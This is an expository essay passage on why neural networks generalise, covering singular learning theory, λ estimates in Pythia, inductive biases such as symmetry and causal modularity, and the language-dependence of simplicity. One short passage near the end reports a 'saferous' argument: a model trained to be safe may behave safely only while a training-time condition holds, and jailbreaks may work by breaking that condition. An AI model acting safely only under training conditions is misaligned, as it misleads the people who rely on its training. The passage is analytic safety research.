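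λ also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes. The weight norm has no such stability. The settings (1, 6) and (2, 3) compute the same function and have the same λ, but their squared norms are 37 and 13.

But λ does depend on the data, so the architecture alone does not determine it. When the data follow y = 0, the model $y = w^2x$ has λ = 1/4. If the data follow y = x instead, the model has a solution at w = 1. Near it the excess loss is about $4(w-1)^2$, which is quadratic, so λ is 1/2.

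### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the weights and multiplies it by $e^{-nL(w)}$, where n is the number of examples and L(w) is the average loss, here the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct output. The total of this product over a region of weights measures how strongly the learner favours that region. The free energy F is minus the log of this total, so the learner favours regions with low F.

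The formula for F follows roughly from the volume law. A setting with excess loss K has $e^{-nK}$ times the weight of the best setting in its region, so only settings with K below about 1/n count for much. They take up a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$. The region's total is then about $e^{-nL} \times n^{-\lambda}$, where L is now the loss of its best setting, and taking minus the logarithm gives

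$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Watanabe proved this under technical conditions, up to smaller correction terms. For a regular model, the penalty is (d/2) log n, the same as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models.

Suppose solution A has an excess loss of 0.01 and a λ of 2, while solution B has no excess loss and a λ of 50. Apart from the loss they share, their free energies are 0.01n + 2 log n and 50 log n.

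| Examples, n | F for A | F for B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 345 | A |
| 10,000 | 118 | 461 | A |
| 50,000 | 522 | 541 | A |
| 54,000 | 562 | 545 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,023 | 576 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 48 log n, at about 52,000 examples. Below that, the learner favours the cruder solution even though a perfect one is available. The change is abrupt because differences in F are logarithms of odds. The formula gives odds of about 250 million to one for A at 50,000 examples, and about 23 million to one for B at 54,000. The terms the formula leaves out could shift these figures considerably.

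### Volume as a code length

Like any prior, a preference for volume is also a preference for short code words in some language. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a code. The sender and receiver share an architecture and a list of representative functions that it can compute. The sender picks a function from the list, sends its code word, and then encodes the data with that function. The length of the code word is the logarithm of a ratio, the total parameter volume divided by the volume of settings that compute nearly the same function. The full message is longer than one encoded using the true source of the data by λ log n, plus smaller terms. Naming a setting to within a tolerance of ε = 1/256 takes about 8 bits if λ is 1, 4 bits if it is 1/2 and 2 bits if it is 1/4, because a larger volume of settings falls within the tolerance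 when λ is smaller.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) links parameter volume to Solomonoff's prior. Troiani and Murfet write a single program that picks weights at random, refines them to increasing precision, and outputs data from the resulting model. They prove that Solomonoff's prior, which includes this program, assigns n examples a code length of at most nL + λ log n, plus smaller terms and a constant for describing the architecture.

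Defenders of short descriptions can fairly cite both results. But the bound on Solomonoff's code length is only an upper bound, so a quite different program might describe the same data in far fewer bits. Murfet disputes the claim that λ equals the length of the program a network has learned, and neither result establishes that claim.

### A program that survives misreading

*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) gives an example in which λ depends on more than length. The example uses Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine by reading that machine's table as code from a separate tape. Murfet supposes that the universal machine sometimes misreads the code.

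Each time an unreliable program reads a symbol, it has some small probability of reading the wrong one. These probabilities are the parameters of the model, and an ordinary program is the setting at which they are all zero. The ordinary program therefore has a neighbourhood of slightly unreliable versions, so λ can be defined for it.

Suppose a program always gives the right answer when the machine reads it correctly, and the machine misreads only one of its symbols, with probability ε. Near ε = 0, the excess loss behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong answer. If a single misreading can make the answer wrong, that probability is roughly proportional to ε and the loss to ε², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ, as an ordinary parameter does.

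Now suppose the machine reads the symbol three times and goes with the majority. It answers wrongly only if it misreads at least twice, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03% when ε is 1%. The leading term of the loss is then of order ε⁴, so the symbol adds only 1/4.

Murfet's general result covers a program that still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of a symbol. The loss then has no terms below $\varepsilon^{s+2}$, so the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2). This bound is conservative, because a wrong answer takes at least s + 1 misreadings, and squaring a probability of order $\varepsilon^{s+1}$ gives $\varepsilon^{2s+2}$. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) proves a bound of 1/(2(s + 1)) for one symbol. For s = 1 this gives 1/4, the value in the majority example, while the earlier bound gives 1/3.

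Length still matters, since each symbol that affects the output can add up to 1/2 to λ and an irrelevant one adds nothing. But two programs of equal length with identical predictions can differ in λ. Suppose each has 100 possible misreadings. In one program, each misreading adds the full 1/2, so λ is 50. The other program gives the right answer after any single misreading, and by Murfet and Troiani's bound its λ is at most 25. With 10,000 examples, their free energies differ by at least 25 × ln(10,000), or about 230, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the program that corrects its errors. Murfet points out that a program can get this protection by running several times and taking a majority vote, though it then takes longer to run.

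The current version of *Programs as Singularities*, from September 2026, limits the claim. No program can correct every error, because no later step can repair a mistake in writing the final state. The bound therefore applies only when errors are confined to a chosen set of places. It doesn't determine λ when the machine can misread anything, including the instructions for error correction, and adding those instructions could raise λ.

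Murfet and Troiani work through a machine that accepts strings of As and Bs containing at least one A. Each of the six rows in its table can go wrong in five ways, which makes 30 possible misreadings. They ran the machine for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the 30, a single misreading never changed the answer. The other six produce only four independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically, because some combinations of errors cancel out. The machine is very sensitive to errors in the instruction to stay in the accepting state when it reads an A. They also examined a second machine for the same task, but calculated λ for only one possible misreading, and it was 1/2 for both machines.

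These values depend on the choice of universal machine. Kolmogorov complexity does too, but the invariance theorem guarantees that its values on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no such theorem for λ, and they describe a universal machine that would be a counterexample to one. The machine recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part, so the part's internal structure has no effect on λ. Parameter volume therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice of language, which for a neural network is the choice of architecture.

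### Trained networks are not Bayesian learners

The theorems describe a posterior, which spreads probability over every parameter setting. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, so it could miss a large-volume solution that the path never goes near. Nobody has proved that it selects solutions by volume. Murfet acknowledges in a post that the relation between gradient descent and the posterior is not understood, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to work on which algorithm training selects among the many that fit the data. The theorems also assume that examples are drawn independently from one source, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe going beyond that assumption as an open research direction.

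*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes how researchers apply the theory anyway. They treat the neighbourhood of a network's weights at each point in training as if it were one of the regions a Bayesian learner chooses between. This proposal has experimental support, but no theorem yet justifies it. Other experiments test the idea of volume more directly by setting a network's weights at random and recording which functions come up most often.

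Murfet's error-correction result in *Simple versus Short* is about errors in reading a program's code. One reader instead took the post to mean that training tends to select programs that are robust to errors in their inputs. According to the post, it is unknown whether training neural networks favours error correction at all. Murfet suggests the "backup heads" of Transformers as a possible case. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a backup head takes over when researchers remove another head. Backup heads are a reasonable place to look, but redundancy could arise for other reasons.

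### Estimating λ in language models

For a large network, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling. If they draw settings near the solution with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau K(w)}$, the average excess loss is about λ/τ when τ is large. With the loss w⁴, for example, the average of τw⁴ is exactly 1/4. The standard estimator, by Lau and colleagues, starts from the trained weights and takes noisy gradient steps, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards their starting values. It then multiplies the average rise in loss by τ.

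The noisy steps are not guaranteed to sample the right distribution. The benchmark *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on networks for which researchers can calculate the true λ, but nobody can do that for a large Transformer. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that estimates of λ can distinguish models trained under different settings when their training losses are similar.

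Urdshals and colleagues used compression as an independent check, working with Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In theory, a model with a higher λ should need more precise weights, since fewer nearby settings work as well. The researchers rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5. The number of values needed increased with the estimate of λ, and linear fits had an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

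This is the best evidence so far that the estimates measure something real in large models, though the lines cover only part of training and leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so some correlation would be likely anyway. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found a problem with the sampling itself. They examined all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the solution. When they made the pull towards the starting weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little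 except that pull.

They therefore drew settings only from a region where the predictions barely changed. The loss there was very nearly quadratic, and fourth-order terms typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. The estimate was in effect a count of the directions in which the loss curves upwards. This count kept growing as they included directions with weaker curvature, so it gave no single value for λ. The measurements showed almost none of the higher-order flatness that makes λ more than a count of used parameters in Murfet's example.

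Ji and colleagues also tested whether estimates of λ show which parts of the model matter for a task, in this case closing nested brackets correctly. The model has 144 components (its attention heads and the blocks of ordinary neurons between them). Without using these estimates, they identified 26 components that carry out the task, mainly by removing components and seeing what changed. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of all 144 components by estimated λ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removing them. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the responsible components, the correlation fell to 0.16.

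The count of curved directions was less informative about when the 26 components that carry out the task developed. Changes in the count between checkpoints had a typical correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of removal for the other 118 components, but only 0.09 for these 26. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the 26 components growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which makes the loss steeper in those directions without adding to the count.

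## The case for several separate kinds of bias

Explanations based on short descriptions or parameter volume put every bias on a single scale. Many network designers instead ask what is true of images, molecules or sentences, and build the answer into the learner one assumption at a time. Pluralists think these particular assumptions are what make learning possible, and that each needs its own study because each holds in some domains and fails in others.

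### Symmetry and locality

Smoothness, one of the properties that people call simplicity, is far too weak an assumption for learning from images. In *Geometric Deep Learning*, Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) consider a function with a small bump, pointing up or down, in each quadrant of its input space. Seeing one bump gives no information about the others. Two inputs give four quadrants, but a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs and so 2¹⁰²⁴ quadrants, more than 10³⁰⁸. A learner that assumes only smoothness would need examples from most of them.

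Bronstein and colleagues therefore add two assumptions about data from the physical world, symmetry and scale separation. Symmetry can make a function f invariant or equivariant under a transformation g. It is invariant if f(gx) = f(x). For example, a picture of a cat still gets the label "cat" after the cat moves to the left. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), as when the outline a network draws around the cat moves left with it. Scale separation means that a coarser version of the image keeps its important features. Convolutional networks use both assumptions. Their convolutional layers are equivariant under shifts, and pooling, which summarises groups of neighbouring values, coarsens the image and can make the final label invariant.

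Convolution also assumes locality, meaning each output depends only on nearby pixels. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, explain that convolution suits photographs because nearby pixels vary together much more than distant ones do, and because the statistics are mostly the same across the image.

The number of weights in a single layer shows how much each assumption removes. In this example, the layer turns one 32 × 32 image into another, and the image wraps round at its edges to keep the arithmetic simple.

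| Assumption built into the layer | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| None (a dense layer) | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 |
| Locality only: each output pixel depends on a 3 × 3 patch | 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 |
| Shift symmetry only: the same weights at every position | 1,024 |
| Both (a 3 × 3 convolution) | 9 |

The convolutional family's advantage comes from which functions the designer kept, not from its small number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a learner can use only weighted sums of nine fixed dense layers with random weights. This family also has nine adjustable numbers. Suppose too that the correct layer is an edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. The convolutional family contains this layer exactly. The best member of the random family will on average reproduce only 9/1,048,576 of the output's variance, or less than 0.001% (taking the pixels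 as uncorrelated and equally variable), so it does hardly better than a layer that always outputs zero. Both families have the same low capacity, but the random family's training and test errors are both very high.

A designer can also keep the wrong symmetries. Bronstein and colleagues point out that a pathologist may treat a tissue slide and its mirror image as equivalent, since the sample can go under the microscope either way up. A mirrored road sign, however, may mean something else.

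### Objects and their relations

Some data have no natural order. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of predicting a solar system's centre of mass from a list of its planets. Eight planets can be listed in 8! = 40,320 orders, and what a dense network learns from one order may not carry over to another. A network can avoid this problem by applying the same function to every planet and then adding or averaging the results.

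Predicting where each planet goes next takes more, because the planets pull on one another. The new state of planet i can then take the form

$$x_i' = f\Big(x_i, \sum_j g(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

where g could compute the force that planet j exerts on planet i, and f the resulting motion. As the same g serves every pair, one system of eight planets supplies 56 examples of it, and the formula works unchanged for nine planets. Battaglia and some of the same colleagues had earlier trained networks of this type to predict a physical system one step ahead. The networks could then simulate thousands of steps, and they transferred to systems with half or twice as many objects.

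A graph network extends the idea to any pattern of relations. Its nodes stand for objects and its edges for relations, and a missing edge means the model assumes that two objects don't affect each other directly. For example, omitting the edges between moons of different planets reduces computation but ignores any pull those moons exert on each other.

A less obvious failure is that a standard graph network gives the same answer for six identical nodes joined in one ring as for six joined in two rings of three. This happens because every node in both graphs has two neighbours exactly like itself. Graph networks also need someone to specify the objects that the nodes represent. Battaglia and colleagues knew of no method, in 2018, that could reliably extract objects from raw images, and they note that an object that breaks apart ought to become several nodes.

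### Modules, causes and combinations

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) proposes a longer list of biases, taken largely from how people reason consciously. One is modularity, the assumption that knowledge comes in pieces that seldom interact. Bouncing balls, for instance, follow their own paths until two of them collide. A designer can build this assumption in by dividing a network into modules and using attention to select the few that exchange information at any moment. Choosing where to divide is difficult because there are a huge number of options. Goyal and Bengio suggest dividing along causal lines.

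The example of a medical test shows what causal structure adds. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Model A stores these three numbers. Model B stores the overall rate of positive tests and the chance of disease after each result. The two models describe exactly the same data. Then an outbreak raises the rate of disease to 10%.

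| Stored number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: share of people who are ill | 1% | 10% |
| Model A: positive tests among the ill | 90% | 90% |
| Model A: positive tests among the healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Model B: share of tests that are positive | 10.8% | 18% |
| Model B: illness among those who test positive | 8.3% | 50% |
| Model B: illness among those who test negative | 0.1% | 1.2% |

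Model A follows the direction of cause and effect, from disease to test result, and needs only one correction, while Model B needs three. Goyal and Bengio assume that most changes in the world begin with one or a few variables, so a learner should prefer models that it can repair locally. Their evidence is the informal observation that people can usually explain such a change in a sentence, and they call the assumption strong. If the hospital switched to a different test during the outbreak, all three numbers in Model A would change too.

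Compositionality is the assumption that the meaning of a whole follows from its parts. With ten colours and ten shapes, a learner that combines meanings has to learn 20 words instead of 100 phrases, and it can interpret combinations that its training source would never produce. It will misinterpret idioms such as "red herring", whose meanings don't follow from their parts. Goyal and Bengio suspect that biases of this kind can help as much as exponentially more data would, when they match the function to be learned.

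Goyal and Bengio think of inductive biases in general as a form of training data. A designer who wants a network to ignore shifts can use convolution and pooling, or can train it on shifted copies of each image. The comparison also suggests a limit to the pluralist's case. They expect even a good bias to matter less on very large datasets, where the flaws of an imperfect one are most apparent. They expect such biases to be more useful when a learner has only a few examples from a new source.

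### Human learners

Psychologists have a version of the same dispute. In the early 2000s, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proposed simplicity as a general principle of cognition, with the mind looking for the shortest encoding of what it encounters. In *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) apply the principle to the puzzle of how children learn grammar, apparently without needing anyone to correct them. English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". If a child concludes that "is" can always contract, every contraction they hear will fit that rule, so it is unclear how they learn the exception.

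A learner that prefers short encodings can still learn an exception to a contraction rule. Suppose that stating the exception takes 50 bits, and that under the unrestricted rule the full and contracted forms are equally likely. Each time the child hears the full form where the contraction is forbidden, the grammar with the exception encodes the sentence in one bit fewer. After more than 50 such sentences, adding the exception shortens the total encoding of the grammar and the sentences.

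Hsu and colleagues start from Solomonoff's result on prediction and review proofs that, given enough examples, the same ideal learner can also judge whether sentences are grammatical and produce new ones. These proofs are a strong argument against the view that learning without correction is impossible in principle, but they are weaker evidence about children, who can at best approximate the ideal learner. Hsu and colleagues also concede that the choice of representation language is crucial for practical learning.

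*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that people and animals have a collection of evolved mechanisms, and find tasks easy when those mechanisms fit them. Tasks with the same formal structure often differ in difficulty, which they shouldn't if formal simplicity determined how hard they are. For example, animals readily learn that a taste predicts sickness, or that a sound or light predicts pain. They learn that a taste predicts pain, or that a sound or light predicts sickness, with great difficulty or not at all, even though the association is formally the same. The difference makes sense in evolutionary terms, because food often causes sickness and external events often cause pain.

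In language, seven-month-old babies can pick up the repetition in syllable sequences such as "ledidi" and "wijeje", and recognise it in new syllables. Adults can learn such patterns in vowels but not in consonants, while rats learn both equally well. Adults also fail to learn noun-noun-verb as a repetition, although they recognise the word classes and can learn other sequences of them. Endress concludes that this repetition isn't in the human repertoire because no language uses it.

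Endress objects to description length more directly with a model of how infants might find words in continuous speech. In a simplified version, the best solution minimizes the sum of the number of words in the lexicon, the number of letters in those words, and the number of words needed to write out the speech.

| Division of "thedogbitesthedog" | Cost |
|---|---|
| Every letter is a word | 9 + 9 + 17 = 35 |
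| The whole string is one word | 1 + 17 + 1 = 19 |
| "thedog" and "bites" | 2 + 11 + 3 = 16 |

This does well, apart from running "the" and "dog" together. But if a listener hears "dog" repeatedly for half a minute and then "pig" for half a minute, Endress calculates that the optimal lexicon under the full model contains "dogdogdog" and "pigpigpig". After two minutes of such speech, it contains "dogdogdogdog". Endress calls the prediction implausible but reports no test of it. The prediction also depends on the code having no way to express repetition. Adding one would remove the problem, which lends some support to Endress's main claim that what counts as simple depends on the operations a learner starts with.

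People do sometimes choose the simpler explanation. In an experiment by Pacer and Lombrozo, participants could attribute a patient's weight loss and fatigue to poor appetite and insomnia as separate causes, or add depression as the cause of those two causes. They preferred the explanation with depression, which has three causes instead of two but leaves only one unexplained. Endress suggests that a common cause lets people hold the facts in memory as one chunk. This may be right, but the experiment fits a preference for simplicity equally well.

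A related question is when parsimonious models serve science better and when complex ones do. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, including Lombrozo and the MDL tutorial's author, Grünwald, took it up in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), which is about scientists' models rather than how people learn. They distinguish parsimony by components, meaning few causes or variables, from parsimony by constraints, meaning that a model fits few possible patterns of data. A model can have one kind without the other. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, while a nonlinear model with one adjustable number can trace the outline of an elephant.

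Dubova and colleagues find that parsimony improves prediction when the simplifying assumptions are sound. For example, there is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models with a few important variables. Wrong assumptions can be seriously misleading. The price of a LEGO set may seem to rise with the age printed on the box, fall with it or be unrelated to it, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. The researchers also describe cases where a complex model should come first. One group of psychologists fitted a machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions, then used it to improve a simpler theory. Dubova and colleagues recommend treating parsimony and complexity as complementary, with parsimony as one tool among several.

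### Counting each assumption in bits

Advocates of one principle can reply that every assumption above saves bits, as a symmetry does. Description length separates convolution from the random family, because writing down the random family takes nine layers of 1,048,576 random weights. In the medical example, recording the periods before and after the outbreak takes four numbers with Model A and six with Model B. Goyal and Bengio also define independent causal mechanisms using description length. The mechanisms should have no algorithmic mutual information, meaning that a description of one does not help shorten the description of another.

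The human evidence can be interpreted the same way. Every prior corresponds to a code, so an animal that easily links taste with sickness has a short code word for that link. Endress accepts that one could calculate a task's complexity for a real learner, given a full list of the learner's basic operations. Some designers of separate biases also want unity. Bronstein and colleagues hope to derive architectures from symmetry, much as Felix Klein organised the different geometries in 1872, and Goyal and Bengio would like a few principles in place of an "encyclopedic list of heuristics". But the unity they want comes from regularities in the world or in human thought, which brevity alone doesn't supply.

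Mirror symmetry shows why the difference matters, because it takes no more bits to state for road signs, where it is false, than for tissue slides, where it is true. In the earlier example of eight lights in a ring, treating mirror images alike reduces the 36 groups of arrangements to 30 and shortens the rule by six bits, whatever the labels mean. Suppose a learner must decide whether a sign orders drivers to turn left, and the training images include no "turn right" signs. A mirror-symmetric rule can fit every example and have the shorter description, but it will classify "turn right" signs as orders to turn left.

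With enough "turn right" signs in the training data, encoding the errors would take more bits than the symmetry saves, and MDL would reject the symmetry. Without those signs, the total number of bits doesn't show that the symmetry will fail. Nor does the total reveal the risk in the two medical models before the outbreak, since each stores three numbers and they fit equally well. Pluralists object that a total in bits leaves out which assumption the designer made, and so when that assumption will fail. A defender of short descriptions can list the assumptions beside the total, but an engineer deciding whether to use the learner in a new setting would then need to consult that list.

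## The case that "simplicity" only names an assumption

A total in bits doesn't show which assumption the designer made, and some philosophers think the word "simple" hides it too. Sterkenburg and two colleagues make this criticism in an August 2026 paper. In classical theory, low capacity has a proven benefit, but capacity is a property of a class of models. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training returns. The three philosophers think that, without a comparable theorem for individual models, the name "simplicity" makes an unargued assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

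### What low capacity guarantees

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical framework for machine learning, starts from a class of rules and a sample of examples drawn independently from one source. The class has the uniform convergence property if, for every margin ε and failure probability δ, some sample size is large enough, whatever the source, that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. The guarantee therefore covers whichever rule the learner picks.

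Whether a class has this property depends on its capacity. The usual measure of capacity for yes-or-no rules is the VC dimension, which Sterkenburg (2024) defines in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* in terms of "shattering". A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter, or infinity if it can shatter sets of any size.

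Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of judging mangoes by colour and softness, which makes each mango a point in a square. Each rule draws a straight line across the square and labels one side good. Such rules can give three suitably placed mangoes all eight possible labellings, but they cannot give any four mangoes all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. The central theorem is that a class of rules has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the dimension is lower.

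Counting adjustable numbers is a poor substitute for this measure. The rules "answer yes when sin(αx) is positive" have a single adjustable number, α, but an infinite VC dimension. To see why, take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and start with α = π, which gives "yes" at all three. Adding 10π to α changes only the answer at 0.1, adding 100π changes only the answer at 0.01, and adding 1,000π changes only the answer at 0.001. Setting α = 101π therefore gives the labels yes, no, yes.

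| x | αx | Without full turns of 2π | sin(αx) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1π | 0.1π | positive | yes |
| 0.01 | 1.01π | 1.01π | negative | no |
| 0.001 | 0.101π | 0.101π | positive | yes |

The same method extends to 0.0001 and beyond, so the class can fit any labels on any number of such points. Description length measures complexity better than a parameter count does in this example, because α needs another digit for each extra point.

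Using a low-capacity class limits the gap between training error and true error but does not guarantee that either is low. If the good mangoes are the ones in the middle of the square, no straight line separates them from the rest, and the training error will probably be high. A learner unsure which class to use can search a series of increasingly large classes, adding to each rule's training error a penalty that grows with the capacity of the smallest class containing that rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasise that neither method relies on the world being simple.

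### Classes and their members

A class of low capacity can consist entirely of complicated rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, has an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder on division by 19 counts. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). Two of the rules that fit are

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

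The first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. Class size gives no reason to prefer f₁, because the standard guarantee for a finite class depends only on how many members it has, and both functions belong to classes of 361. Of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, 361 are straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, like f₁, and 361 are cubics of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, like f₂.

Each class fails when the true function belongs to the other. If f₂ is the true function, even the best line is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, because the difference between f₂ and a line is a cubic, which can be zero at no more than three of them. For the same reason, if f₁ is the true function, every member of the second class is wrong on at least 16 inputs. Building the second class from the three examples looks like cheating, but a learner who had happened to fix that class in advance would have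 had the same guarantee as one who had fixed the lines. The theorem therefore can't explain why nobody would fix the second class in advance.

Ebtekar and colleagues give more general results of this kind. If every rule in a class of yes-or-no rules has its answer reversed wherever a fixed function equals 1, the VC dimension of the class stays the same, however intricate that function is. Small weights have no special status in a linear model either, because the usual bound for weights within some distance of zero also holds for weights within the same distance of any other point chosen in advance.

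Large neural networks fall outside the classical guarantees because the networks in the random-label experiment could fit labels that had no pattern. Also, if a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, even the best possible rule has a true error of 10%. A network that fits the training set perfectly therefore has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its true error, however much data it is trained on. A theorem that guarantees a vanishing gap can't apply to such a network, yet some learners that fit noisy data perfectly still predict well.

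Sterkenburg and colleagues reconstruct theorists' usual explanation of why neural networks predict well in three steps. First, among the solutions that fit the data perfectly, training consistently selects a particular kind, such as the one with the smallest weights. Second, the theorist interprets this as a preference for simple functions. Mikhail Belkin, for example, describes choosing the smoothest function that fits the data as "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Third, the theorist concludes that this preference is why the network predicts well. In linear models, the first step is a theorem about which solution training finds. The theorem doesn't show that this solution has low error on new data, and calling the solution simple doesn't show it either.

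### "Grue" and the choice of language

Sterkenburg and colleagues think anyone is unlikely to prove the missing theorem, because the simplicity of a single hypothesis depends on the language that describes it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the standard example in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

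Whether "grue" seems more complicated than "green" depends on which words a person grew up with. To an English speaker, "grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a time. But somebody who grew up with "grue" and the matching word "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" the more complicated word.

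Two small codes make the symmetry exact. The first uses 0 for green, 10 for blue, and 11 for a change at time t between the two colours that follow. The second uses 0 for grue, 10 for bleen, and 11 as before.

| Hypothesis | Code with "green" and "blue" | Code with "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 0 (1 bit) | 11 0 10 (5 bits) |
| All emeralds are grue | 11 0 10 (5 bits) | 0 (1 bit) |

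If each bit halves the prior weight, the first code favours green by 16 to 1 and the second favours grue by the same ratio. Examining a million emeralds before t changes neither ratio, because the two hypotheses agree on all of them.

Ebtekar and colleagues adapt the puzzle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding afterwards, and let "saferous" mean "safe while E holds, dangerous otherwise". Training a model on safe responses then also trains it on saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such a condition.

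The reversal also occurs beyond colour words. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) proves that for any finite set of hypotheses, some universal language puts their description lengths in any order one chooses, even if all the hypotheses fit the same finite body of data. Muhlstein also rules out choosing the simplest language, because every language is the shortest to describe when it is the one used to write the descriptions.

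*The Wrong Razor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the correspondence between priors and codes. Fortuin (2026) argues in a workshop talk, *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, that any definition of simplicity depends on a prior belief or a system of representation.

Every inductive bias is therefore a form of parsimony, but this has no consequences for any learner until someone chooses the description language.

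### Does the language stop mattering?

Defenders of description length answer with the invariance theorem, which says that changing the universal language changes lengths by at most a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the order of the choices matters. If two languages are fixed first, the difference per symbol shrinks to nothing as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, one can then choose languages that make the difference as large as one likes. Real learning problems are of the second kind because the dataset has a fixed size. The labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, for example, take about 166,000 bits to list, or 21 kilobytes. The theorem's constant is bounded by the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other, which could easily be longer than that.

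Even a small constant can decide the prediction. In the emerald example it is 4 bits, and no evidence from before t can outweigh them. The theorem is reassuring only when the learner's data will eventually distinguish between the hypotheses.

*Realism about the external world* (2026), an adversarial collaboration about a theory built on algorithmic probability, gives a more careful defence. Researchers in this field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine, and on this view the theory's predictions are only those that are the same for every machine. This rule is sound for theorems, but by Muhlstein's result it excludes every claim that one of two hypotheses is simpler, and explaining a particular network requires such claims. *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (2014), a paper in algorithmic information theory, also acknowledges that the constant is ambiguous,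 and finds the justification of Occam's razor "more mysterious" still.

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's predictor doesn't escape the problem, even though it considers every program and eventually predicts well whenever a computable process generates the data. The predictor comes in infinitely many versions, one for each universal machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Leike and Hutter that any way of acting, in any environment, can count as optimal by Solomonoff's standard for some choice of universal machine.

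The predictor succeeds because of dominance, not because it favours short programs. Any other positive weights on all the computable hypotheses would also make a predictor converge on the truth. Sterkenburg had already argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that the supposed preference for simplicity is a specific assumption, which he calls "effectiveness", roughly that something computable produces the data.

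An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam makes it difficult even to treat Solomonoff's method as an ideal that practical learners approach. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2.

For example, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). If ties go to 0, Putnam's construction gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Although the pattern is obvious, Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. More sophisticated predictors fail on less obvious sequences. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this failure only because it is uncomputable, so every program that approximates it loses the universal reliability that made it attractive.

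The notion of approximation is also too permissive, because any computable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that it is informative to say that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. But he thinks it may be significant if a network's preferences match those of a particular compression algorithm, because that would identify a bias whose suitability researchers can then study.

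### Other ways to close the gap

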